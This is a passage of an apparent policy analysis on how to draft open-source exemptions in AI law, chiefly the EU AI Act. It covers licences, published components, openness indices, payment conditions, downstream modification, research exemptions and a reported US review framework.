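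Meta's timing is even more suggestive, since it released Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's power to impose fines began. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) confirms that the licence is Apache 2.0. In *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, Saini (2026) quotes Amanda Brock, who heads the open-technology group OpenUK, calling it "markedly different from Llama" because it has no commercial restrictions. Saini describes the release as an attempt to win developers back from Chinese models such as Kimi K3. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'*, adds that Meta wanted to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and to strengthen its case for government support in the United States. None of these commercial and political motives depends on European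 compliance requirements.

The exemption was probably worth little to either company. Both also offer closed models, so they need staff who can write the documentation anyway. The regulator's pressure was also mild. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office had relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expected to continue them after August 2026.

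Moonshot, by contrast, tightened its licence. When it released K3's weights, in the week before the Commission could start imposing fines, it kept a display requirement like K2's and added the separate agreement for large hosting firms. The simplest explanation is that it wanted revenue from the companies hosting its models. But this does not show that Moonshot weighed the exemption and rejected it, because K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and probably took so much computing power to train that it would have lost the exemption under any licence.

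The new terms also made it easier for the US government to restrict Moonshot's business. Interconnected cites the former US official Peter Harrell, who thinks downloading open weights might count as an exempt transfer of information, which the government would find hard to prohibit. A contract with Moonshot is plainly a business transaction, which the Commerce Department may be able to block and which sanctions would forbid. A Chinese developer therefore has a legal reason, unrelated to the EU, to choose a plain licence. Moonshot evidently decided that the revenue was worth the risk.

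Llama's exclusion of EU developers is the clearest case of law changing a licence. The Decoder reports that Meta attributed the exclusion to "regulatory uncertainties" around the AI Act. The Act appears to have made the licence more restrictive, although Meta was pressing for lighter rules when it gave this explanation.

Better evidence would come from licence changes that commercial motives cannot easily explain. For instance, a developer might offer an open licence only to users in the EU, or remove a clause soon after the AI Office objected to it. It would be weaker evidence if a developer used an open licence for models below the systemic-risk threshold and a restrictive one for models above it, because companies have always found it easier to give away their smaller models.

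## Writing the list of what must be published

An open licence gives people rights only over what the developer has published, which may be very little. An exemption therefore also needs a list of the parts a developer must release. The EU AI Act lists the model's weights, information on its architecture and information on its usage. A developer that publishes these can keep its training data and training code private and still qualify, provided it meets the Act's other conditions.

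In its guidelines, the European Commission asks developers to publish this material clearly, in enough detail and in a suitable format for people to use, modify and pass on the model. The usage information must at least cover the kinds of input and output the model handles, its capabilities and its limitations. It should also explain what a business needs to build the model into a product, such as instructions, infrastructure and software tools. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), developers can often meet the information requirements with a model card, the short description they usually post beside a download, but present model cards are not good enough.

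### What each part allows an outsider to do

People who download a model may want to run it, fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples), audit how the developer made it, or reproduce it by training it again from scratch. The EU's list covers running and fine-tuning.

| Published part | What it makes possible | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, architecture and code for running the model | Running it privately, testing its behaviour, fine-tuning it | Checking what it learned from |
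| Training data | Searching for private, abusive or copyrighted material | Seeing how the developer used the data |
| Training code | Studying the method and reusing it on other data | Reproducing this model without its data |
| Documentation | Understanding the developer's choices quickly | Verifying that the account is true |

Weights support one kind of audit, because researchers who have them can probe a model much more thoroughly than people who can only send it questions. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that used open models to expose weak safeguards.

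Other problems can be found only when the training data is public. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) gives the example of LAION, an open collection of images for training image generators. Auditors who searched it found pornography, misogyny and harmful stereotypes. With only the weights of a model trained on LAION, they could have shown that it produced such images, but not which pictures it had learned from.

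Reproducing a large model is too expensive for nearly everyone, even if they have all the parts. The main reason to publish training data is therefore to allow audits, since searching a dataset costs far less than training a model on it.

### What developers leave out

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse examined 40 text generators and 6 image generators that their makers described as open. They judged the text generators on 14 dimensions in three groups: availability (such as weights, data and code), documentation (such as model cards and scientific papers), and access and licensing. On each dimension, they gave a model 1 point if it was open, 0.5 if partly open and 0 if closed, and they linked each judgement to public evidence.

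They illustrate the method by comparing BloomZ, a chat model based on BLOOM, with Meta's Llama 2. The BloomZ team published its training code, documented its data in detail and described its work in peer-reviewed papers. Meta published scripts for running Llama 2 but not its training code. It described the original training data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources" and withheld the million or more human comparisons of answers used in fine-tuning.

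The text generators BloomZ, Ai2's OLMo Instruct and LLM360's AmberChat came close to full openness. Roughly the bottom third offered little besides weights. Meta, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral all ranked low. Most models in the bottom half came with only generic descriptions of their training data. Among the image generators, only Stable Diffusion stood out for its openness.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse think companies chose those phrases to avoid legal scrutiny. This is plausible, but the survey scored only what companies had published, and a company might also want to hide its choice of data from competitors. In *Why Europe needs the OSAID*, a presentation for the Open Source Initiative, Maris goes further and accuses companies of exploiting the Act's "imprecise exemption" for open-washing. The 2024 survey cannot confirm this, because the duties that the exemption waives did not apply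 until August 2025. It is more useful as a baseline for spotting later changes, such as a developer no longer publishing its test results once it can claim the exemption.

Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) have since expanded the survey into the European Open Source AI Index, which now uses 15 features. On 27 August 2026 it ranked 123 text models, including these:

| Model | Developer | Place |
|---|---|---|
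| YuLan-Mini | Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence | 1 |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 2 |
| OLMo | Ai2 | 4 |
| GPT OSS | OpenAI | 61 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 66 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 82 |
| Gemma | Google | 83 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | 86 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral AI | 96 |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 118 |
| Lumo | Proton | 123 |

Small differences in rank mean little. If the index still scores each feature in half points, the 15 features allow only 31 different totals, so many of the 123 models must be tied. Proton came last with an assistant whose underlying model it had not disclosed. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) accused Proton of setting "a new record in open-washing".

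Large companies can be open when they choose. Meta's speech-recognition model, Omnilingual ASR, ranks 16th for openness, 70 places above Llama 4, and OpenAI's speech-recognition model, Whisper, ranks 20th. These companies may have less to lose by opening a speech model than by opening the models on which they compete most directly.

The European Open Source AI Index is a curated selection that leaves out many lesser-known models, so its ranking cannot show what share of all open models are only partly open. The selection has also changed so much since 2024 that the ranking cannot show whether the exemption has made developers less open.

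### Parts that meet the requirement but help nobody

A developer can also publish every part on the list but make some of them useless. Yew and colleagues suggest several ways to do this, though the evidence that anyone has used them is much stronger for some than for others.

Vague documentation is common, Meta's description of Llama 2's data being one example, but nobody has shown that a developer wrote vaguely to qualify for the exemption. Doing so would be easy. Suppose a developer knows from its own tests that its model misreads one in five Polish contracts. It could write that "performance may vary between languages", which is true and mentions a limitation. The Commission's demand for clarity and specificity should rule this out, but an official would first have to find out that the developer knew more. A drafter could require developers to publish the test results behind any statement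 about capabilities or limitations, so that a vague sentence would not be enough.

Withholding safety filters or watermarking tools from a downloadable model is still a hypothetical tactic. A developer could profit by selling a hosted version that included them, while European businesses that used the downloadable model might have to build their own to comply with the AI Act. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse found that makers of image generators don't always document their safety measures, but this doesn't prove that they withhold them for profit.

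The Commission's guidelines would probably not prevent a developer from withholding its filter, because they ask for information about the tools a business needs, and a developer could describe the filter without releasing it. If developers had to publish every filter, attackers could practise against the filters until they found ways past them. A safer rule would let developers withhold a filter if they publish test results for the model without it, so that businesses at least know what they have to fix.

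Some models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, are too expensive for almost anyone to run. But nobody has shown that a developer made a model expensive to run in order to gain an exemption, and doing so would also raise the developer's own costs.

A size limit would be a poor response because it would exclude honest developers of large models. People who can't run a large model themselves can still use it through a hosting company, provided the licence lets anyone offer that service. Volunteers also shrink released models to fit on cheaper machines by storing the weights less precisely. A model that runs only on the developer's own chips is a more serious problem, since hosts and volunteers can do little about it. The law should therefore require that the model run on hardware and software that anyone can buy or rent.

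### What people do with partial releases

Critics of open-washing may undervalue model weights. Lee and colleagues studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run and modify AI models on their own computers. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort the posts by topic, and closely analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments.

Some members were purists about the term "open source". One group insisted on having the code and data needed to rebuild a model from scratch. Another applied the traditions of software licensing so literally that it would call an AI system open source even if the code for running it were open but the weights were not.

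Pragmatists cared more about what they could do with a release. One called the source of a language model "economically useless" because so few people could afford to retrain it, and thought the weights far more valuable. Members used open weights to keep sensitive data on their own machines, including one who used a model in therapy and had to protect patients' privacy. Another calculated that processing 8 billion tokens (chunks of text) at home cost $20 in electricity, versus $400 through the cheapest online service. After one member released WizardVicunaLM, a fine-tuned model, others donated computing power to train larger versions and shared the results.

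None of this required the original training data. Lee and colleagues conclude that partly open releases can support real innovation, and that people should use the term "open-washing" more precisely. This is a good objection to treating every release without data as a sham. If a legislature wants more people to run and adapt models, the EU's short list covers most of what those people need.

The objection is weaker when the exemption is meant to avoid duplicate paperwork. People on the forum had chosen to run models themselves, so we can learn little from the study about what regulators, copyright holders or people harmed by a model need. A user may be happy with weights alone, while an official has no way to learn from them how the developer tested the model. Some forum members also thought companies released weights partly for a political reason, to make later regulation pointless, since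 nobody can recall a model once it has spread.

The study also suggests that drafters should pay more attention to whether a release works. Members complained about difficult installation and incompatible file formats, and spent much of their time fixing these problems. Lee and colleagues recommend that developers make models compatible with widely used software from the day of release, which would help most of these users more than a scientific paper would.

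### Whether to require training data

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, approved in October 2024, is much stricter than the EU's list. According to the organisation's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev*, the definition requires unrestricted access to the weights, the complete training data, and the code for creating the dataset and for building and training the system. A developer that cannot distribute the training data may instead provide enough detail for others to reproduce it. Llama does not meet the definition because Meta has not released its training data, heise online's *Open Source Initiative presents AI definition* reports.

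The most disputed part of the definition lets developers describe data they cannot distribute instead of releasing it. Paris and colleagues note that critics have repeatedly faulted the Initiative for not requiring open data. An auditor cannot search a description for abusive images, and the web pages a developer lists may have changed or disappeared. The rule also makes it easy for developers to claim that distribution is impossible when it would only be awkward.

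But a strict data requirement would exclude developers with good reasons to withhold data, such as the Māori broadcaster mentioned earlier or a hospital that trains a model on patient records. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* views the Initiative's compromise favourably.

A drafter who wants to require developers to publish their data can make them justify withholding each dataset separately. A developer would publish every dataset it may lawfully share, name the others and state what prevents it from sharing each one. It could then withhold a licensed news archive, but couldn't use that archive as a reason to withhold everything else.

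Whether the list should include training data depends on which duties the exemption waives. The AI Act still requires exempt developers to publish a summary of their training content, which is some reason to leave data off its list. If a law waived that duty too and left data off the list, the public would know almost nothing about what a model was trained on.

The Initiative also insists that a model either meets the threshold for openness or does not. Without a clear definition, it argues, "open source" could become a marketing buzzword. In *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a discussion on the Initiative's forum, one contributor cited Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's survey and replied that a single definition gives corporate lobbyists "a single pressure point". The contributor preferred to score several elements by degree. But lobbyists can also press for changes to how a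 score is calculated, and fewer people will notice a change in how much a model card counts than the removal of a whole requirement.

### Buying points cheaply

The research firm Artificial Analysis already publishes such a score. Under its *Openness Index Methodology*, the firm rates each component from 0 to 3 and combines the ratings. Artificial Analysis (2025) gave OLMo the top score of 89, while NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 scored 67. Unlike a pass-or-fail definition, a score recognises partial efforts, but it also lets a developer make up for withholding one component by publishing another. For example, Artificial Analysis averages its ratings for the data used in initial training and in later fine-tuning, so a developer that fully publishes one and withholds the other gets half the available marks for data.

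Suppose a law adopted Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's 14 dimensions and exempted any model that scored at least 7. A company called Elder has published its model's weights under an open licence and described the architecture, but wants to keep its data and code secret.

| Dimension | Elder's points | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the original model | 1 | None |
| Weights of the fine-tuned model | 1 | None |
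| Open licence | 1 | None |
| Architecture description | 1 | None |
| Model card | 1 | €3,000 |
| Installable software package | 1 | €2,000 |
| Open online access to the model | 1 | €10,000 |
| Training code, code documentation, two sets of training data, data sheet, preprint and peer-reviewed paper | 0 | None |
| **Total** | **7** | **€15,000** |

Elder starts with 4 points and buys the other 3 for €15,000. Each purchase is of some use to the public, but none reveals anything about how Elder trained the model. A university team that has published both sets of weights, both sets of data and its training code under an open licence fails with 6.5 points, because it has only partly described the architecture and has not yet written anything else.

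The legislature might respond by tripling the points for each of the two data dimensions. The maximum would rise from 14 to 18, and the pass mark, which is half the maximum, would rise from 7 to 9. Elder would then fail with 7 points. But if Elder described each dataset just well enough to count as partly open, it would gain 1.5 points for each and pass with 10. The university team, which had published everything Elder was hiding, would score 10.5.

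Liesenfeld and Dingemanse predicted that companies would lobby to have the easiest dimensions count most, and called their chart of scoring methods "a manual for lobbyists" as well as a means to counter them. Their index also shows how far a good performance on some features can outweigh a gap in others. OpenChat, a model built on Meta's Llama 3, ranks 26th, while Llama 3 itself ranks 117th. OpenChat's developers were open about their own work but could not reveal Meta's training data. A law that relied on the total score would treat OpenChat as one of the more open models, even though nobody outside Meta can examine most of what it learned from.

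A score can still help a buyer compare models, especially if the buyer can see the separate ratings. But if a score determines which models get legal relief, the law needs at least a minimum for each essential part, so that points earned elsewhere can't make up for a shortfall. Those minimums will then mostly determine which models qualify.

### Matching each part to a duty

A group at the Linux Foundation developed the Model Openness Framework, which sorts releases into three classes instead of adding up points. The framework covers 17 components of a model's development, including code, data and documentation, and suggests open licences for each (*Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents*, 2026). The lowest class is Class III, Open Model. Class II, Open Tooling, adds the software for training and testing a model, and Class I, Open Science, aims to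 open every stage of the work.

A developer moves up a class by publishing more components under open licences. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports the view that classes are more meaningful than a calculated index because they direct the developer towards the next class. Classes also defeat Elder's strategy, since a software package cannot replace missing training code.

The framework's classes describe how complete a release is, however, and a law needs to know which duties the release makes unnecessary. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Unbundling AI Openness*, argue that policymakers should assess data, code, documentation and other components separately because each affects different policy goals. That fits the option, described earlier, of waiving only the duties that openness already fulfils. Applied to the AI Act, it might work like this:

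| What the developer publishes | Duty the law could waive |
|---|---|
| Weights and a basic description | None of the documentation duties |
| Detailed instructions, capabilities and limitations, and the origin and selection of the training data | Informing firms that build on the model |
| A full account of training and testing, with results, computing resources and energy use | Keeping technical documentation for the authorities |

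Elder would gain nothing under this arrangement until it published the information it wanted to hide. But officials would have to check several sets of conditions instead of one, and small developers would have to understand them all.

A short mandatory list is easier to apply, and it is enough if the legislature mainly wants to put usable models in people's hands. A list based on what people can do with each part might read:

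> The developer must publish everything a competent outside engineer needs to run the model, fine-tune it and check its stated capabilities, using hardware and software that anyone can buy or rent. If the developer tested the model with an unpublished safety filter, it must also publish results without the filter.

This condition would exclude weights in an unreadable format and models that run only on the developer's own chips. Elder would still qualify without revealing its data, so meeting the condition should not excuse it from explaining how it trained the model.

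## Writing the conditions on payment, versions and timing

A developer can publish a complete model under a good licence and still charge people for using it, sell a better version, or take the model down a year later. An exemption therefore needs conditions on money and time as well as on the release itself.

### Whether payment should matter

Whether a developer's income should count depends on why the legislature created the exemption. If the exemption removes paperwork that open publication makes redundant, income should not count, because the paperwork is redundant whether or not the developer earns money. If the exemption is meant to spare developers who cannot afford to comply, income should count as good evidence that a developer can. If the exemption is a reward for giving the public a model, a developer that charges for the model has not earned it, though one that sells related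 services may have.

The AI Act's rule on payment appears only in Recital 103 of its preamble, not in Article 53(2), which exempts open general-purpose models. The recital denies the open-source exceptions to components that are "provided against a price or otherwise monetised", and counts technical support, other related services and most uses of personal data as monetisation. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) accordingly describes the Act as disqualifying any monetised open-source product. Read literally, the recital would disqualify a free model whose developers also sell help installing it.

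The European Commission's guidelines are more lenient about services. Paragraphs 85 to 89 sort the main arrangements as follows.

| Arrangement | Monetisation? |
|---|---|
| Dual licensing: free for academics, paid for businesses or for use above a certain scale | Yes |
| Users must buy support, training or maintenance to get the model | Yes |
| Paid support without which the model would not work | Yes |
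| The model is available only on the developer's own site, which charges users or shows them paid advertisements | Yes |
| Users must provide personal data for any purpose except the model's security | Treated the same way |
| Optional support, updates, plug-ins or premium versions, sold alongside a free model | No |
| Transactions between microenterprises | No |

On personal data the guidelines are stricter than the recital, which also lets developers use data to improve compatibility with other software.

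### Income that is hard to see

A condition that forbids income encourages firms to earn it elsewhere. Suppose Gorse, a cloud company, gives away a model and makes its money by renting customers the servers they run it on. Hazel, a project of eight people, gives away a translation model and earns €300,000 a year helping hospitals install it. A literal reading of recital 103 would disqualify Hazel, because its support is plainly related to its model, while Gorse could argue that it sells only computing. The exception for transactions between microenterprises would not help Hazel, because hospitals are too large to count as microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff. Hazel keeps the exemption under the guidelines, since hospitals can use the model without buying anything, but a court could follow the recital instead.

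Drafters will do better to look at what users must give up than at what the developer earns. The guidelines mostly take this approach, but they leave a gap for security repairs. They count paid support as monetisation if it is inseparable from the model or its security and the model would also not work or be accessible without it. A model whose software has a known security flaw still works, so a developer could give away the flawed version and sell the repair. The guidelines even list update systems among the acceptable extras.

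A payment condition could read:

> No one may be required to pay, view advertising, provide personal data or buy anything from the developer or a connected company in order to obtain, run, modify or pass on the model. The developer may verify users for security and sell optional services. It must publish any security fix it gives to paying customers.

Gorse and Hazel would both qualify. Hazel would lose any revenue it could have earned from security repairs, but it would not have to produce any beyond those its customers had already paid for.

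### A free version beside a better one

Premium versions are harder to deal with because the guidelines don't make clear whether they are exempt too. A hypothetical company, Fennel, spends most of its budget on one pre-training run, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from a huge amount of data. Fennel gives one copy of the resulting model a little more training and publishes it under Apache 2.0 as Fennel Basic. It gives another copy months of extra training in law and accounting and sells access to it as Fennel Pro. It also sells Fennel Max, a larger model from a separate pre-training run. None of the three models is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

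Basic is exempt if Fennel has published the required information, and Max is not exempt because nobody can download it. Pro's status is unclear. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one pre-training run as the same model, so Basic and Pro count as one model. Fennel could argue that this model is open, since anyone can download Basic, and that Pro is a permitted extra. It would then write no documentation for either. An official could answer that neither version is exempt, because Pro's weights are also part of the model and Fennel has not published them.

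The most sensible reading is that Basic keeps its exemption when Fennel sells Pro, and that Pro never had one. But that means separating two versions that the guidelines treat as one model, so a drafter should settle the matter in the law. The choice of unit determines who is exempt:

| What the law judges | Basic (free) | Pro (sold, same run) | Max (sold, separate run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version separately | Exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |
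| Each pre-training run, and one open version is enough | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt |
| Each pre-training run, and every version must be open | Not exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| The whole product family, and every model must be open | Not exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |

The family rule would stop Fennel from using an exempt model to advertise products that nobody can inspect. It would also end the exemption for Google's Gemma models, because Google sells access to Gemini. Google would probably respond by writing the documents or publishing less. A family is also hard to define. If the test is a shared name, Fennel can avoid the rule by renaming Basic.

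Judging each version separately is better, and it leaves Fennel little to exploit. Fennel has to document all of Pro's training, including the run that Pro shares with Basic, so the exemption for Basic saves Fennel hardly any work. The rule is more of a nuisance for a volunteer project that publishes a small update every week, so such a project should be able to make one declaration covering every later version it releases on the same terms.

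The European Commission defines a model broadly because, according to its published answers to common questions, developers change their models constantly and nobody has yet found a good boundary between a new version and a new model. The broad definition suits duties that should follow a model throughout its life, such as assessing systemic risk. A law can keep it for those duties and apply the exemption to individual versions.

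The same definition lets some closed developers postpone the paperwork without opening their models. Models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission accepts that this grace period may still cover a "release" happening now. Until then, a firm could keep improving an old model and selling the results under new names. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a stricter early draft would have treated a provider's own modification as creating a distinct model if it took more than about 3 × 10²¹ operations. Drafters could restore such a limit for grace periods, though some developers might then stop improving their old models to stay under it.

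### Weights that arrive late

A provider's duties under the Act begin when it first supplies a model on the EU market. The guidelines count paid online access as supply, along with chatbots and some internal uses, such as running a process essential to a service for customers. A company that opens a paid service in January and publishes the weights in September is therefore subject to the full documentation duties for eight months. But it may skip the documentation in the hope that no official will ask for it before September. If none does, the company will have sold access for eight months without competition from other hosts, and then claimed the exemption without ever having prepared the documents.

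To prevent this, the exemption should begin on the day the developer meets every condition, and it should not cancel duties that arose earlier. The company would still owe its January documents in September, and publishing the model would not protect it from a fine for the months when the model was closed.

This rule could penalise a careful developer that wants outsiders to test a model online before it releases weights it can never recall. A few weeks of testing would trigger the full documentation duties. The law could allow, say, 30 days of free public testing before the duties begin. That would be long enough to find some serious faults but of little use to a firm hoping for eight months of income.

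### Models that stop being open

Some developers may open a model to attract users and close it once people depend on it. If Fennel publishes Basic 1 but keeps Basic 2 private, the public still has Basic 1. Judging each version separately is fair, because Basic 1 remains exempt and Basic 2 never qualifies. A duty to keep every future version open would discourage developers from publishing the first.

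Withdrawing permission for a version that is already public does more harm. A business that has built its product on a free model may have to pay whatever the developer asks once the licence changes. The exemption should therefore require an irrevocable licence for each published version, which the developer can end only for a user who breaks its terms. Apache 2.0 describes its copyright grant as irrevocable, but the MIT licence doesn't mention revocation. If MIT is on a list of automatically approved licences, the law should also bar a developer who claims the exemption from revoking the grant.

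Fennel could also keep the licence unchanged but take down the download. This matters little once many people have copies, because they can share them. But a developer could post the weights for one afternoon and claim the exemption for years. The exemption should last only while the complete release is available from some public source, whether or not the developer runs it. A small project could meet this condition for free by leaving its files on Hugging Face.

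Irrevocable licences deprive honest developers of some control. A developer might discover that its model repeats private medical records from the training data and need to take the model down quickly. The law should allow removal for legal or safety reasons without penalty.

If a developer stops offering a model for download but keeps selling access to it, the exemption ends and the developer has to document training that may have happened years earlier. Exempt developers should therefore keep their raw training records, such as lists of data sources and logs of computing time. Keeping these records costs much less than writing full documentation, and most developers probably do it already.

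### When another firm changes the model

Anyone can modify an open model and sell the result, so the law needs to specify when the modifier takes on a provider's duties. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the AI Act does not address this. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual sign is that the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The Commission chose a fraction because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model.

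For example, if the original model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a firm that modifies it becomes a provider if the modification uses more than 10²⁴. A firm that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it must use a fallback threshold. For models without systemic risk, this is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², which is thirty times lower than the threshold in this example. The open-source exemption makes this problem worse because it waives the duty to document computing resources. If an exempt developer doesn't publish the figure, the small firms that build on its model could face duties they would otherwise avoid. Requiring the developer to publish its training compute would solve this with almost no extra work.

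A modifier that crosses the Commission's compute threshold has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. In 2025 the Commission expected few firms to cross the threshold, but one apparently did within a year. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that, according to a Cursor executive, only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model came from K2.5. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computation as Moonshot, or nine times the threshold. The exact ratio is uncertain because The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports the quarter as a share of pre-training alone.

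Cursor did not mention K2.5 when it launched Composer 2. The Decoder reports that the connection came out only after Moonshot's employees examined the model. Moonshot did not complain about permission and called the arrangement an "authorized commercial partnership" in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). But an official who doesn't know where a model came from can't apply the one-third test. Modifiers should have to name the model they started from, as Cursor later did when it announced *Composer 2.5*.

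The test is also a poor guide to changes that take little computation. For models without systemic risk, it counts only computation that directly contributes to changes in the weights. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) notes that this separates methods that update a model's parameters from those that only supply it with extra material while it runs. A firm could also remove a model's safeguards with a little retraining and stay far below one third. The Commission could still treat that firm as a provider, because the fraction is only an indication, but the firm would have little warning.

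Hacker and Holweg suggest looking at the kind of change instead. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reports that they would count substantial fine-tuning, training on human or AI feedback, and removing safeguards as substantial modifications, but not new instructions or minor adjustments. This would cover the firm that removes safeguards, but it would also turn many hobbyists into providers, since they often fine-tune open models and share the results. For documentation duties, the one-third test is the better compromise. A legislature worried about missing safeguards should regulate their removal directly.

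### Companies that pretend to be strangers

The rules on modification let one corporate group act as two unrelated firms. Fennel could set up a subsidiary to publish Basic, then have its sales company turn Basic into Pro using a tenth of the computation that went into Basic. The subsidiary would be exempt because Basic is open. The sales company would claim that it had modified another firm's model too slightly to become a provider. Nobody would then have to document Pro, which is available only to paying customers.

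Two sister companies could also divide up a large modification. Suppose the original model took 9 units of computation. One company adds 3 units, exactly a third, and publishes the result. The other adds 4, a third of the new total of 12. Together they have added 7 units to a model that took 9, but neither has added more than a third of the computation that went into the model it received.

The guidelines partly prevent this, because they treat work done on a provider's behalf as the provider's own. But a sister company could still claim to be working for itself. The law should therefore treat all companies under common control as one developer, and add up their training and their charges to users. Under this rule, Fennel would have to document Pro, and the two sister companies would have to count all 7 units.

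Honest groups would have to track what their subsidiaries do with each model. Control should be defined as the power to direct a project's decisions, through ownership, votes or a contract. Many open projects depend on donations from companies that sell AI, and if a donation counted as control, a foundation could lose its exemption because of something a donor did.

### Combining research with an open release

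The Act's research exemption is more valuable than its open-source exemption. Article 2(6) takes a model out of the Act entirely if its developer created it and put it into service solely for scientific research and development. The developer then doesn't owe even the copyright policy and training summary that open developers must still provide. Yew and colleagues note that the exemption does not clearly exclude commercial research. They expect some firms might move work into research knowing the results could "leak" into products.

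A company called Juniper might try to use both exemptions. Its research lab trains a model without writing a copyright policy or training summary, then publishes the weights under Apache 2.0 with a scientific paper. Juniper's product company downloads the model, as anyone could, trains it a little more and sells access. The lab claims it only did research, and the product company points out that its extra training stayed below the one-third threshold.

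Publishing the model may defeat this plan. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, argue that Article 2(6) covers putting a model into service (supplying it directly for its first use or using it oneself) but not placing it on the market. The Commission accepts that even a free open release can count as placing a model on the market. However, the Act's definition requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity", which Wernick and Meding consider ambiguous. Juniper would struggle to show that its lab's work was not commercial, but a university working with Juniper might succeed.

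If publication does end the research exemption, ordinary academics lose it too. Conferences such as NeurIPS encourage researchers to publish their models and code, and Wernick and Meding warn that academics lack the time, money and expertise to meet duties written for companies like Google. The open-source exemption would spare many of them the technical documentation, but only if they met its conditions. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) suggests that many people who publish on Hugging Face may wrongly believe they meet those conditions. The Commission raised its threshold for general-purpose models to 10²³ operations, ten times the figure in its draft, because non-commercial groups had trained several of the smaller models purely for research.

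A better rule would let researchers keep the research exemption when they publish a model, but end it when they or a connected company first use the model in a product. The provider's duties would then also cover the original training, so Juniper would gain nothing by starting in the lab. A university that later sold a product based on its own model would have to describe data it had gathered years before, so it would need to keep a list of its sources.

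An unconnected company that builds a product on a university's model should not change the university's status, because the university cannot control what others do with its work. But if that company stays below one third, nobody has to tell the public what data the model was trained on. The legislature can accept this gap for the sake of open research, or it can ask researchers to publish a short summary of their training data with the weights. The summary would take the least effort then, while the researchers still remember what they used.

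## Deciding whether powerful open models stay exempt

A model can meet every condition on licences, published parts and payment and still be dangerous. If it could find and exploit flaws in hospital networks, publishing it would give that ability to anyone with the hardware to run it. A legislature has to decide whether powerful models should lose the exemption. The EU AI Act withdraws the exemption from the most capable models. The US federal framework of August 2026 reportedly reviews only closed models, so publishing the weights would exempt even a very capable model from review.

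### Where the EU exemption ends

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of an open model above that limit loses the waivers and must test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. It must also protect the model against theft, though this achieves little once anyone can download the model.

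Engineers estimate training computation by multiplying the number of weights in use by the number of tokens in training, and then by six. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is almost four times the limit. DeepSeek's V3, released five months later, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the same formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, about a third of the limit. The presumption therefore covers Llama 3.1 but not V3, even though DeepSeek reported that V3 did better on most of its tests.

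The European Commission can correct both kinds of error. It can designate a model below the limit as a systemic risk, based on its test results, number of users and other evidence, and the provider of a model above the limit can argue that the model poses no such risk. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the limit or will cross it. According to the Act's preamble, early notice is especially important for planned open releases, because compliance is harder to secure after publication.

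### What is known about the US framework

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the order's statement that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

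The framework that carries out the order is not public. Officials described it on 4 August to a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Reporters learned its contents from unnamed sources, and Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* gave the fullest account.

| Feature | What is known | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Public order |
| Length of review | Up to 30 days before release | Public order |
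| Tests of hacking ability | Classified | Public order |
| Covered models | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | Unnamed people |
| Open models | Excluded | Unnamed people |
| Meaning of "state-of-the-art" | No clear definition | Unnamed people |
| Handling during review | High-security storage, access logs and limits on the company's own staff | Unnamed people |

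In *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Ramkumar (2026) adds that the relevant capabilities are in cybersecurity and hacking. His sources, also unnamed, expected the framework to cover models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or SpaceX.

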